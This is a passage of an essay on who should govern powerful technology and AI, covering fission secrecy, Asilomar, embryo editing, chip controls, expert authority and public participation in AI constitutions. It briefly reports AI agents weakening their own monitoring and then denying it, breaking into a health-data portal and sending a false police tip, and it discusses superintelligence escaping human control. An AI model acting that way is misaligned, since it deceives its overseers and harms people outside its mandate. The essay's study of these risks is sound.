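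The report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Spies helped the Soviet project, a factor the report had not discussed. Popper's argument about predicting discoveries does not rule out this kind of forecast, because the discovery had already been made and the authors only had to judge how long others would take to repeat it.

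The scientists' foresight was good, but it gave them almost no influence. James Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, and an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says nobody knows whether Stimson ever saw the report. A committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its scientific panel soon reported that it saw no acceptable alternative. Szilard then organised a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago. Another 67 signed a version at another site, but the petition did not reach President Truman before Hiroshima.

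In 1939 a handful of physicists could decide what to publish about nuclear fission. By 1945 they had given the government an atomic bomb, and officials no longer needed their consent. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international agency that would run only the dangerous activities and leave other research free. The United States put a revised version to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the arms race went ahead.

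Later efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons did better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties, inspections, controls on nuclear materials and pressure from allies all probably contributed. This weakens one of Mechanize's main examples, since dozens of countries could have built such a powerful weapon and didn't. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of those countries had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable answer, but the United States still chose to make those promises.

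### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

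In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Researchers almost everywhere seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

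They replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the risk of the experiment. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary precautions, while riskier ones would need sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside. Scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for every laboratory it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, as experience suggested that most experiments were safer than people had feared.

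This is one of the clearest examples of a small group steering a technology. The biologists stopped early, started again cautiously and changed the rules as they learned, much as Collingridge later recommended. This was easier because only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and a seven-month pause set them back little. But nobody can say how much harm the rules prevented. No serious accident has come to light, either because the precautions worked or because there was little danger to begin with. The same doubt applies to the repairs made to computers before the year 2000.

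Critics have mostly objected to what the meeting left out. Its organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained within months that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Later scholars, including Susan Wright, Sheila Jasanoff and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, argued that the biologists had defined the problem as a technical one, which made them the natural people to solve it. Questions about who should profit from the technology, or whether some safe uses were still wrong, then seemed irrelevant.

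The organisers could defend the narrow agenda on practical grounds. They had less than four days, and a meeting that tried to settle the ethics of altering humans would probably have agreed on nothing. But the narrow agenda also suited scientists who wanted to avoid legislation. Stanford applied for a patent on a basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the pause, and investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech less than two years later.

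The public had a say in at least one place. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build, and halted the riskier experiments for several months. A board of local residents studied the evidence and then approved the work with extra safeguards. This suggests that biologists had less to fear from outsiders than many of them thought.

Leaving weapons off the Asilomar agenda was a more serious omission. Around the time of the meeting, the Soviet Union was secretly building up a large biological weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques, despite a treaty banning such weapons. A wider agenda would not have stopped it. As Dafoe's account would predict, the restraint held among scientists who wanted each other's good opinion and government grants, but did not affect a military programme that needed neither.

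### Editing human embryos

In 2012 researchers published CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method of changing genes. Doctors can use it to treat a patient's own cells, but scientists can also use it on an embryo, and the resulting child would pass the changes on to later generations. Many European countries had already agreed in a 1997 treaty not to make heritable changes. In December 2015, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society, but it had no power to enforce its statement.

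In November 2018 a journalist revealed that a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had created gene-edited embryos, and He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV because their father was infected, although doctors already had safer ways to keep the virus from reaching a child. A third edited baby was born the following year. Several scientists abroad had known about the plan or the pregnancy, but none had made it public.

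The reaction was much stronger than the earlier rules. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. Through 2025, nobody publicly reported any further births from edited embryos.

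A widely shared norm failed to stop one determined scientist but prevented others from copying him openly. This is hard to explain if people have no control over technology. But embryo editing is a fairly easy technology to restrain, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A country that edited embryos would also wait at least twenty years for any economic advantage. Pressure to edit embryos may grow as the technique improves. In 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company that studies whether embryo editing can be made safe.

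| Case | Who acted | How | How long it held | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and a few colleagues | Private appeals | A few weeks | Most agreed, but the Paris team refused |
| Fission, 1940 | Physicists and journal editors | Checking papers before printing | Until 1945, later under government control | Germany and the Soviet Union continued their own work |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Seven project scientists | Secret advice | Never took effect | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
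| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven biologists, then the Asilomar meeting | A voluntary pause, then conditions on grants | Seven months for the pause, longer for the rules | Most laboratories complied, but the Soviet weapons programme did not |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientific bodies, then governments | Public statements, then criminal law | Since CRISPR appeared, with one known exception | No country explicitly allowed it by 2020 |

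In all the successful efforts, nearly everyone had to go through some institution, such as a journal, a funding agency or a fertility clinic. People also acted before large profits or armies depended on the technology. Heritable gene editing is the only one of these technologies that people have come close to stopping, so the record gives some support to the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people can steer AI but not stop it.

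### Which cases to count

Anyone can make humanity look helpless or powerful by choosing the right examples. Suppose people seriously tried to stop 100 technologies and stopped 20 of them. If historians write about 90% of the 80 that arrived but only 20% of those that didn't, readers will hear of 72 failures and 4 successes, and the success rate will seem to be about 5% instead of 20%. An inventor who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves even less evidence.

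People looking for examples of restraint can make the opposite mistake and credit a campaign with ending a technology that disappeared because it was expensive or didn't work well. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear power as a technology that regulation held back, but high building costs and cheap gas also held it back.

*No True Scotland* accepts that recent societies may teach us more about our own, but argues against leaving out surprising cases just because they are old or obscure. One of its examples is Cahokia, a complex, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. Such cases are good evidence that civilisations don't all have to follow a single path, but weaker evidence about AI, because Cahokia did not compete with rivals who could copy an invention within months.

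The cases of fission and genetics have their own bias. They are well known partly because eminent scientists worried about them and left letters, reports and memoirs. Most inventors never organised an effort to restrain their technology, so these cases are better evidence of what happens when experts try than of how often they try.

### How AI differs

Szilard's plan needed the agreement of a few laboratories whose leaders mostly knew each other. AI has more builders, who work in rival companies and countries. They would also lose far more by pausing. The biologists of 1974 gave up some months of publications, whereas a company that stops developing AI may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to competitors. Governments also expect military benefits from AI, so it is close to the conditions under which Dafoe's mechanism is strongest.

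Finished AI models are also much easier to spread than bombs or edited embryos. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download and run. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects that once such models are good enough to run the agents that people now run on company platforms, the platforms will no longer be able to control those agents. He expects the agents will then spread as far as the available computing power allows. The Asilomar rules relied on bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but a downloaded model works anywhere with suitable computers.

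Computing power may be a chokepoint for every AI developer. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore under an international agreement, but thought the United States could not monopolise it, because the Soviet Union could probably mine its own. Advanced chips are much harder for a country to make itself. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Building the whole supply chain would probably take a country many years. Clark quotes researchers who think international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon, because many plans for halting dangerous AI depend on it and delay will make tracking harder.

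Tracking chips would work better for the training of new models than for the use of existing ones, which takes far fewer chips. It would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and better algorithms cut this number to a third every year. After four years, it would take about 1,200 chips, which are much easier to hide. Under those assumptions, chip controls would work for a few years, about as long as Franck and his colleagues expected secrecy to work.

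## Do experts have the right to decide for everyone?

If chip controls gave the world a few more years, someone would have to decide how to use that time. Skill at building safe AI does not give anyone the right to make that decision for everyone else. Two speakers raised this problem in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference organised by the institute behind Friendly AI.

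### The people in the room

Jamais Cascio argued that the first superintelligence would carry its makers' assumptions, because people make software. Even if a program evolves by trial and error and nobody understands the result, someone chose its goal and the test of success. Cascio did not think this was bad in itself, because it gives people a chance to build machines that benefit them, but he worried about assumptions the makers don't notice. They might sincerely say they have our best interests in mind but mean something different by it than we would.

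In a talk published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Cascio said that everyone has a stake in such a large change, and that it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring it about without including them. Friendly AI would mean little, he told the audience, if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant. He also argued that people whose interests a decision ignores have a reason to fight it, and that the conflict could set off the kind of disaster the planners wanted to prevent. Cascio preferred to open the software to millions of collaborators, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a Singularity democratic.

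James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the same institute, described as magical thinking the idea that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab would solve the world's problems (*Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, 2007). People who worry about nuclear war work on arms control, diplomacy and international policing, and he wanted people who worried about AI to do the same. About 40 countries had already agreed in 1996 to restrict trade in supercomputers and some kinds of software. Hughes also suggested licences for AI, like those drivers need because cars are dangerous. Only governments may own nuclear weapons, so he suggested that perhaps only governments should own AI above a certain level.

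Hughes acknowledged that the international police force he proposed would probably need powerful AI to catch dangerous AI, and might control its own AI only about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield. He called Friendly AI "a good project" but objected to treating it as a substitute for politics.

The rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico was much harsher. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he accused believers in the Singularity of favouring "technocratic elitism over democratic deliberation". He thought they had already picked an ideal future and wanted to impose it instead of working one out with everyone else. He accepted that they were a marginal group, but paid attention to them partly because powerful people could easily adopt a diluted version of their ideas. That reason looks stronger now than in 2007, since the heads of the largest AI companies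 also talk about superintelligence.

Carrico also compared the group to a religious cult. A commenter on Carrico's blog, who signed as "Utilitarian", replied that one could make similar comparisons about environmentalism or socialism, and that critics still had to examine the arguments themselves. The commenter also noticed that part of the critique depended on valuing democracy for its own sake as well as for its results. This is probably the main point of disagreement. Experts who reliably made better decisions would have a strong claim to decide for everyone if democracy mattered only for its results, but making better decisions would not be enough if people are entitled to a say in what happens to them.

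### Fixing a bug

The technology blogger Brian Wang defended Friendly AI by comparing it to fixing the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, and nobody thought it undemocratic that the public didn't vote on the code.

Wang's comparison fits much of safety work. Banks, their customers and their regulators all wanted programs that got the date right. Hardly anyone wants an AI agent that weakens its own monitoring and then denies it, as one of OpenAI's agents did in 2026, so an engineer who finds out how to prevent this is not overruling anybody.

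But the comparison doesn't cover the decisions that worried Cascio. There is a correct answer to what year follows 1999, but people disagree about how a superintelligence should weigh liberty against safety, or the interests of animals against those of people. The Y2K programmers also worked for the computers' owners, who could reject a repair and had the same power afterwards. In the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2001, the programmers would have given a machine nearly absolute power over the world.

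One rough test is whether people with opposing politics would want the same result from a piece of work. Nearly everyone wants AI to refuse to help a terrorist make a plague. But a dissident in a dictatorship and the police officer looking for her want different things from an AI that can answer questions about organising a revolt. Whoever trains it has to favour one of them, and expertise in training AI doesn't help them decide which.

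### What experts leave out

The economist Glen Weyl grew up among technology executives and worked for years in the technocratic style he later criticised. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) argued that experts who insulate themselves from the public will fail even at their own goals. All formal models must leave things out to be usable, and their makers tend to have similar backgrounds, so they overlook similar things. Outsiders may know what is missing but have no way to tell the experts, who mostly ask the public for votes, ratings or survey answers. Experts communicate with each other by writing papers and arguing in seminars, which suggests they know how much a rating leaves out.

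One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. In the mid-twentieth century, government economists used such patterns to decide how much to stimulate the economy. Businesses noticed and began to plan for the inflation, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. The economists had modeled people as if they would not react to the policy. Designers who give a superintelligence a model of what humanity wants could make the same kind of mistake, and they might not have a decade to correct it.

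Weyl's history is somewhat one-sided. He lists many disasters and mentions only in passing that technocracy has had a few great successes. Experts also planned the campaign that eradicated smallpox. One of the disasters he lists is the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, when Stalin's circle treated people who warned of starvation as enemies. That was at least as much a failure of dictatorship as of expertise. His cases do support the more modest claim that plans fail worse when the people they affect cannot get a warning through.

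Weyl thinks this means the project of designing a friendly AI can't be completed as its supporters have posed it, because one small community's terms will never capture everything that matters. He compares it to asking how to make sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public, when most people would rather not have a dictator. He recommends institutions that stop any small group, or any machine, from gaining that much power. He also asks engineers for more technical work of a somewhat different kind, which is to build AI whose goals and faults outsiders can understand, even if it works a little less well, so that they can criticise and correct it.

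*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) uses a thought experiment to show what a purely technical view of safety might overlook. In it, engineers have solved alignment, and companies use superintelligence in an economy with very little regulation. The companies that keep the largest share of their earnings after paying wages, taxes and their owners grow fastest. If two companies start out equal and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 15%, the second will be about six times as large after 20 years. Competition would therefore select for companies that pay workers and shareholders as little as possible, even if no programmer chose that goal. These companies would take over the economy, and eventually even the rich would get nothing from them.

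Pueyo assumes that governments do almost nothing to stop this, so the scenario isn't a forecast. But a group that only checked whether each machine obeyed its owner would find nothing wrong.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a related complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, when governments were beginning to spend heavily on AI safety and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce. They argued that the technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI together with the social systems it is part of. According to Stanford Ethics in Society's account of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, participants noted that work on safety usually leaves out community advocacy groups, but nobody was sure what role such groups should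 have.

Some people think a broader definition of safety would make the field worse. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana objects to using one term for preventing human extinction and for deciding how many women in headscarves appear in AI-generated pictures of mechanics. He has a point about terminology, since a team with a vague task may do none of it well. But even if the two problems had separate names, someone would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

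Friendly AI's supporters can reply that they proposed extrapolated volition partly to guard against their own blind spots. This answers the charge of arrogance better than the charge of blindness, because no outsider could have checked the result. Modern developers have a different partial answer, which is that their models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people of all kinds. But the developers still decide which of the model's answers to reward, and the unnoticed assumptions Cascio described would affect those decisions.

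Researchers' blind spots are a good reason not to let them take an irreversible step, since it would then be too late to use anything they had missed. But none of this is a reason to stop technical safety research, because the usual remedy for blind spots is to let more people examine the work.

### When the experts are right

The philosopher David Estlund argued that even experts who had no blind spots and knew what was best would not be entitled to impose it. He called the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life, but the patient can refuse it. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, uses Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority to ask whether a superintelligence could have the right to govern. The distinction applies equally to the people who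 would build one.

Consent is simpler in a hospital, because each patient can decide separately. A superintelligence that changes the world would also affect the people who said no to it. If everyone had to agree, a single person could block either building it or banning it. So the right to decide has to come from a procedure that people can accept even when they lose, such as an election or a treaty ratified by elected governments.

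Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study threats to humanity, applied this kind of criticism to their own field in the 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They pointed out that even the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on values. Some researchers count it as a catastrophe if humanity survives comfortably but never develops the advanced technology it could have had, though many people would be content with that future. Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic to base the study of everyone's survival on the beliefs of a small, powerful and unrepresentative minority.

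The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers experts a better defence than the claim that they know more. On his account, someone has legitimate authority over you if following their instructions helps you do what you already have reason to do. Passengers want to land safely, for example, so a pilot should obey air traffic controllers without asking for an explanation every time. But Raz limits this to cases where people can judge how well the authority performs. People can judge air traffic controllers by the millions of landings they have guided, but nobody has a record of launching superintelligences, and the 2022 forecasting tournament found no way to identify people with reliable views on such distant risks.

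A more common defence is that the public would decide worse. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters are incompetent enough to justify restricting who takes part in politics. Somin (2026), in *Liberalism's Uneasy Relationship with Democracy*, doesn't go that far. He says democracies generally have freer and happier citizens than other governments, but warns about widespread voter ignorance and majorities that oppress minorities. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so an ordinary person has little reason to spend months studying AI.

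These are serious problems, and AI makes them worse because it is technical and changes quickly. But they show only that voters make mistakes. Anyone who wants experts to rule must also show that people can find the right experts and keep them honest. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was practically impossible. In a 1985 book, he argued that decisions about nuclear weapons depend on moral judgements as well as technical ones, and that knowing how missiles work doesn't make anyone better at the moral ones.

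People who want to move fast also reply that people will die during a delay who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. If a good superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of waiting would mean 30 million more deaths. But if a bad one would kill all eight billion people, a year's delay would still save lives on average, as long as it cut the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations. It also leaves out any medical progress during the delay, although less powerful AI might find many of the same cures.

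Whether to wait therefore depends on how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and reasonable people will differ. Someone with terminal cancer might gladly accept a 5% risk of human extinction for a cure, while a healthy parent of young children might be horrified. An expert can estimate the 5%, but has no special knowledge of whose preference should win. Voters can also weigh the harm of delay once someone explains it to them. That harm is still a reason to avoid very slow procedures, since consulting for two years means waiting two years.

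Expertise does not give a company or institute the authority to launch something irreversible on its own judgement, even if that judgement later proves correct. This objection does not apply to someone who studies how models fail and publishes the results, because other people remain free to ignore them.

### Experts with something to gain

The Singularity Institute had no product to sell in 2007, but by 2025 much of the public discussion of superintelligence came from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this explains what the companies say. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argued that warnings of catastrophe let executives present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need huge investments, little regulation and the power to make the important decisions themselves.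 If superintelligence is inevitable and only a responsible company can build it safely, any attempt to slow that company down looks reckless.

He also thinks the warnings distract people from harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers when an algorithm times their every movement. He points out that citizens can debate whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how it was trained, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

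The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) makes the charge more bluntly in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accusing AI companies of claiming to respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Anthropic faced the argument in November 2026, after Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that people there commonly thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had constantly argued that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted, or would vote, for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

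Companies don't normally hold a vote before they release a product. Legislatures set the rules, and a company that follows them has some public authorisation. This is a reasonable defence for releasing a chatbot but a poor one for building superintelligence, because legislators wrote most of the laws that apply to these companies without considering whether to allow it. Lovely's claim that people would vote against superintelligence is only a guess, but companies that are sure of public support could prove it with a vote.

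O'Sullivan is less convincing when he treats the danger as mainly a story that benefits its tellers. A warning can be useful to the person who gives it and still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which would wipe out most of these companies' value. The contrast between present and imaginary harm has also weakened since O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025. When an AI agent breaks into a government health-data portal, the loss of control that safety researchers warned about is a present harm too.

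Conflicts of interest matter even if every executive is sincere. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth another $10 billion to everyone else, but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release would leave the world $30 billion worse off on average. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and it gains $5 billion on average. An honest executive who looked only at the company's accounts would approve the release.

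Societies usually deal with this by separating the people who do the work from those who make the final decision. A drug company tests its own medicine, since it knows the most about it, but a regulator decides whether it can go on sale. Regulators and politicians have their own interests, and governments may want powerful AI for their armies. It still helps if the people deciding lose their jobs when things go wrong and don't get rich when a release goes ahead. Safety researchers at a company can do valuable work under this arrangement, and outsiders have good reason to want them to publish it, but their employer shouldn't have the last word on whether the work is good enough.

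### The pets of a kind owner

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) asks what would be wrong if the experts succeeded completely. He starts from a remark that *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970: once computers took control, people might never get it back, and with luck the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Friendly AI is an attempt to make sure that the owner is kind, but Sparrow thinks people should not want to be pets at all.

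His reason comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. On a more familiar view, known as negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. By that standard, an enslaved man is free if his master happens to be gentle and never gives him an order. Republicans say he isn't, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. The man has to keep his master in a good mood and does everything with his master's permission.

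Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is "arbitrary" here if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of other people's interests as those people see them. A tax office interferes with everybody, but in a well-run democracy it doesn't dominate them, because it has to follow laws that citizens can challenge in court and change through elections. A master who does only good still dominates the people under him, because nothing forces him to take account of their interests.

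| Who has power | Interferes? | Can people stop it? | Free by negative liberty? | Free by the republican standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel master | Often | No | No | No |
| A gentle master | Never | No | Yes | No |
| A well-run democracy | Yes, through laws | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A friendly superintelligence | Only to help | No | Mostly | No |

The last row is Sparrow's argument that power is compatible with freedom only if whoever holds it has to give reasons that people accept, and if people can stop them when the reasons aren't good enough. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly.

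Sparrow considers several ways people might stay free under a superintelligence. One is for the machine to ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. He agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but a superintelligence would keep consulting people only as long as it chose to. Another is for its makers to guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but answers that the machine could still do harm if it wanted to, so people would still depend on its wishes. They would be free only if its design made such a wish impossible, and he doubts that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, since its idea of what is good for people might come to differ from theirs.

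Pettit also suggests a practical sign of freedom, the "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. People who lived with a superintelligence would know they survived only because it allowed them to. Sparrow expects they would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and would find it hard to make plans without worrying about how it might react.

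His argument doesn't depend on technical failure, so it would still hold even if alignment were perfect. It is a particular problem for extrapolated volition, because the machine would act on what people would want if they were wiser, whereas Pettit's definition refers to their interests as they judge them now.

The most obvious reply is that a dependent life without disease or poverty might be better than an independent one with both. Someone whose child is dying may not care much about the eyeball test. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they recognise what they would give up, which the usual lists of benefits leave out.

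The philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a problem for republicanism in general. If the capacity to interfere is enough to take away freedom, then any group strong enough to protect you also dominates you, because its members could turn on you together. An army could do this, and so could most of your neighbours, so nobody would ever have been free. Republicans can answer that a crowd that would first have to organise is different from a master who can act at once. Even if that answer fails for human societies, Simpson's objection does little to weaken Sparrow's case, because a single superintelligence would not have to persuade anyone to join it.

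The guarantee seems to be the weakest point in his argument. If a machine could not want to harm people, calling it their master would be a bit like calling gravity their master. Gravity limits what everyone can do, but nobody has to flatter it. But someone would have chosen the machine's permanent wants, and the people living with that choice could never contest it, so their complaint would be against the designers.

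The same thing happens if the machine obeys. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that does what the company asks and shuts down on command. The machine would dominate nobody, but the company could interfere in anyone's life, and no court or army could stop it. Even if its directors were kind, everyone else would depend on their staying kind. Hughes made a similar point in 2007, when he said that very powerful people would need to be friendly too. His proposal to let only governments own the strongest AI would not solve the problem unless citizens could still remove a government that owned one.

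Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider researching AI at all, and he calls work on friendly AI a distraction. His argument doesn't support going that far, because domination requires power that nobody can check, and most AI systems don't have it. The argument does weigh heavily against trying to build an unstoppable machine and make it kind, even as a purely technical project, and it supports research on how to limit what AI can do and how to keep it subject to a shutdown command that no single company or government controls.

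## Would wider participation or wider access work better?

If no single company or government should control a superintelligence, more people have to be involved. Cascio's proposal to open the software to millions of collaborators combined two ways to involve them. *Participation* gives people a say in decisions about AI, such as how a model should behave or whether anyone should build a superintelligence. *Access* gives them the technology itself. People can have one without the other. Citizens can vote on nuclear power without owning a reactor, and billions of people own phones without having any say in their design.

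### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles such as being honest or avoiding insults. During training, an AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model learns to give answers like it. Anthropic's staff normally write the list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help make decisions about technology, asked 1,002 American adults to write one instead.

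*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the US public voted on how an AI should behave. The participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on statements on Polis, a website for large online discussions, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant.

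Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers selected statements that had high support in both. Each statement's score was roughly the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose the first group contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of that group agree with a statement but only 60% of the second group do. About 83% of all participants support the statement, but its score is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is below the constitution's cut-off of 0.723. A statement with about 85% support in each group would reach the cut-off.

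*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because one group cannot outvote the other, but it protects only groups that are large and distinct enough for the software to find. If 1% of the people in each group were blind, a principle that made AI harder for them to use could score 0.98 even if every blind participant objected.

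The participants paid more attention to disabled people than Anthropic had. About half of the ideas in their constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but theirs put more weight on accessibility and objectivity, and more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. So letting the public write the principles did not make the model worse. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to decide what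 to do when two principles conflict, as they do in most hard questions.

The participants had little power. The researchers wrote the 21 opening statements, set the cut-off so that the result had as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded the winning statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That question seemed irrelevant in 2023, but it needs an answer now, because by July 2026 a Claude model was able to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. No one asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more powerful models. Anthropic had no obligation to adopt any principles from the exercise, and in March 2024 it added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

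### Surveys and stand-ins

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They did not have to read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

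The 80% figure may overstate the Spec's popularity. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content but held back on allowing erotica for adults and political messages tailored to particular audiences. The reviewers were reasonably concerned that participants had judged single answers. Someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored political message may not have thought about a campaign that sends ten million. But OpenAI could have raised that concern with the participants and asked again, and it did not check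 the final proposals with them either. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules, which override all the others, so the public had the least influence over them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of exercise as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. "Control" is too strong a word, because the participants had some influence but OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the decisions.

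A newer experiment tested a way to involve people in far more decisions than they have time for. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) studied AI agents that deliberate about AI policy on behalf of individual people. Such agents could attend hundreds of technical discussions, and might also consider confidential information that a company or government could not show to the public. In a study with 746 people, participants preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred taking part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly. If people had rated those two options 5 and 7 out of 10, for example, the agents would have scored about 6.4.

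The agents moved policies toward what the people they represented wanted, but an agent had more influence if it was told to be wordier or less cooperative. People who knew how to instruct an agent would in effect have extra votes, whereas in an election a stubborn voter's ballot counts the same as anyone else's. Organisers could limit how much each agent says, but then people would look for other ways to gain influence. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

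### Polls, petitions and ballots

In all three experiments, the organisers decided what to ask. When pollsters asked Americans about superintelligence itself, most opposed building it soon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. In a 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63% said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

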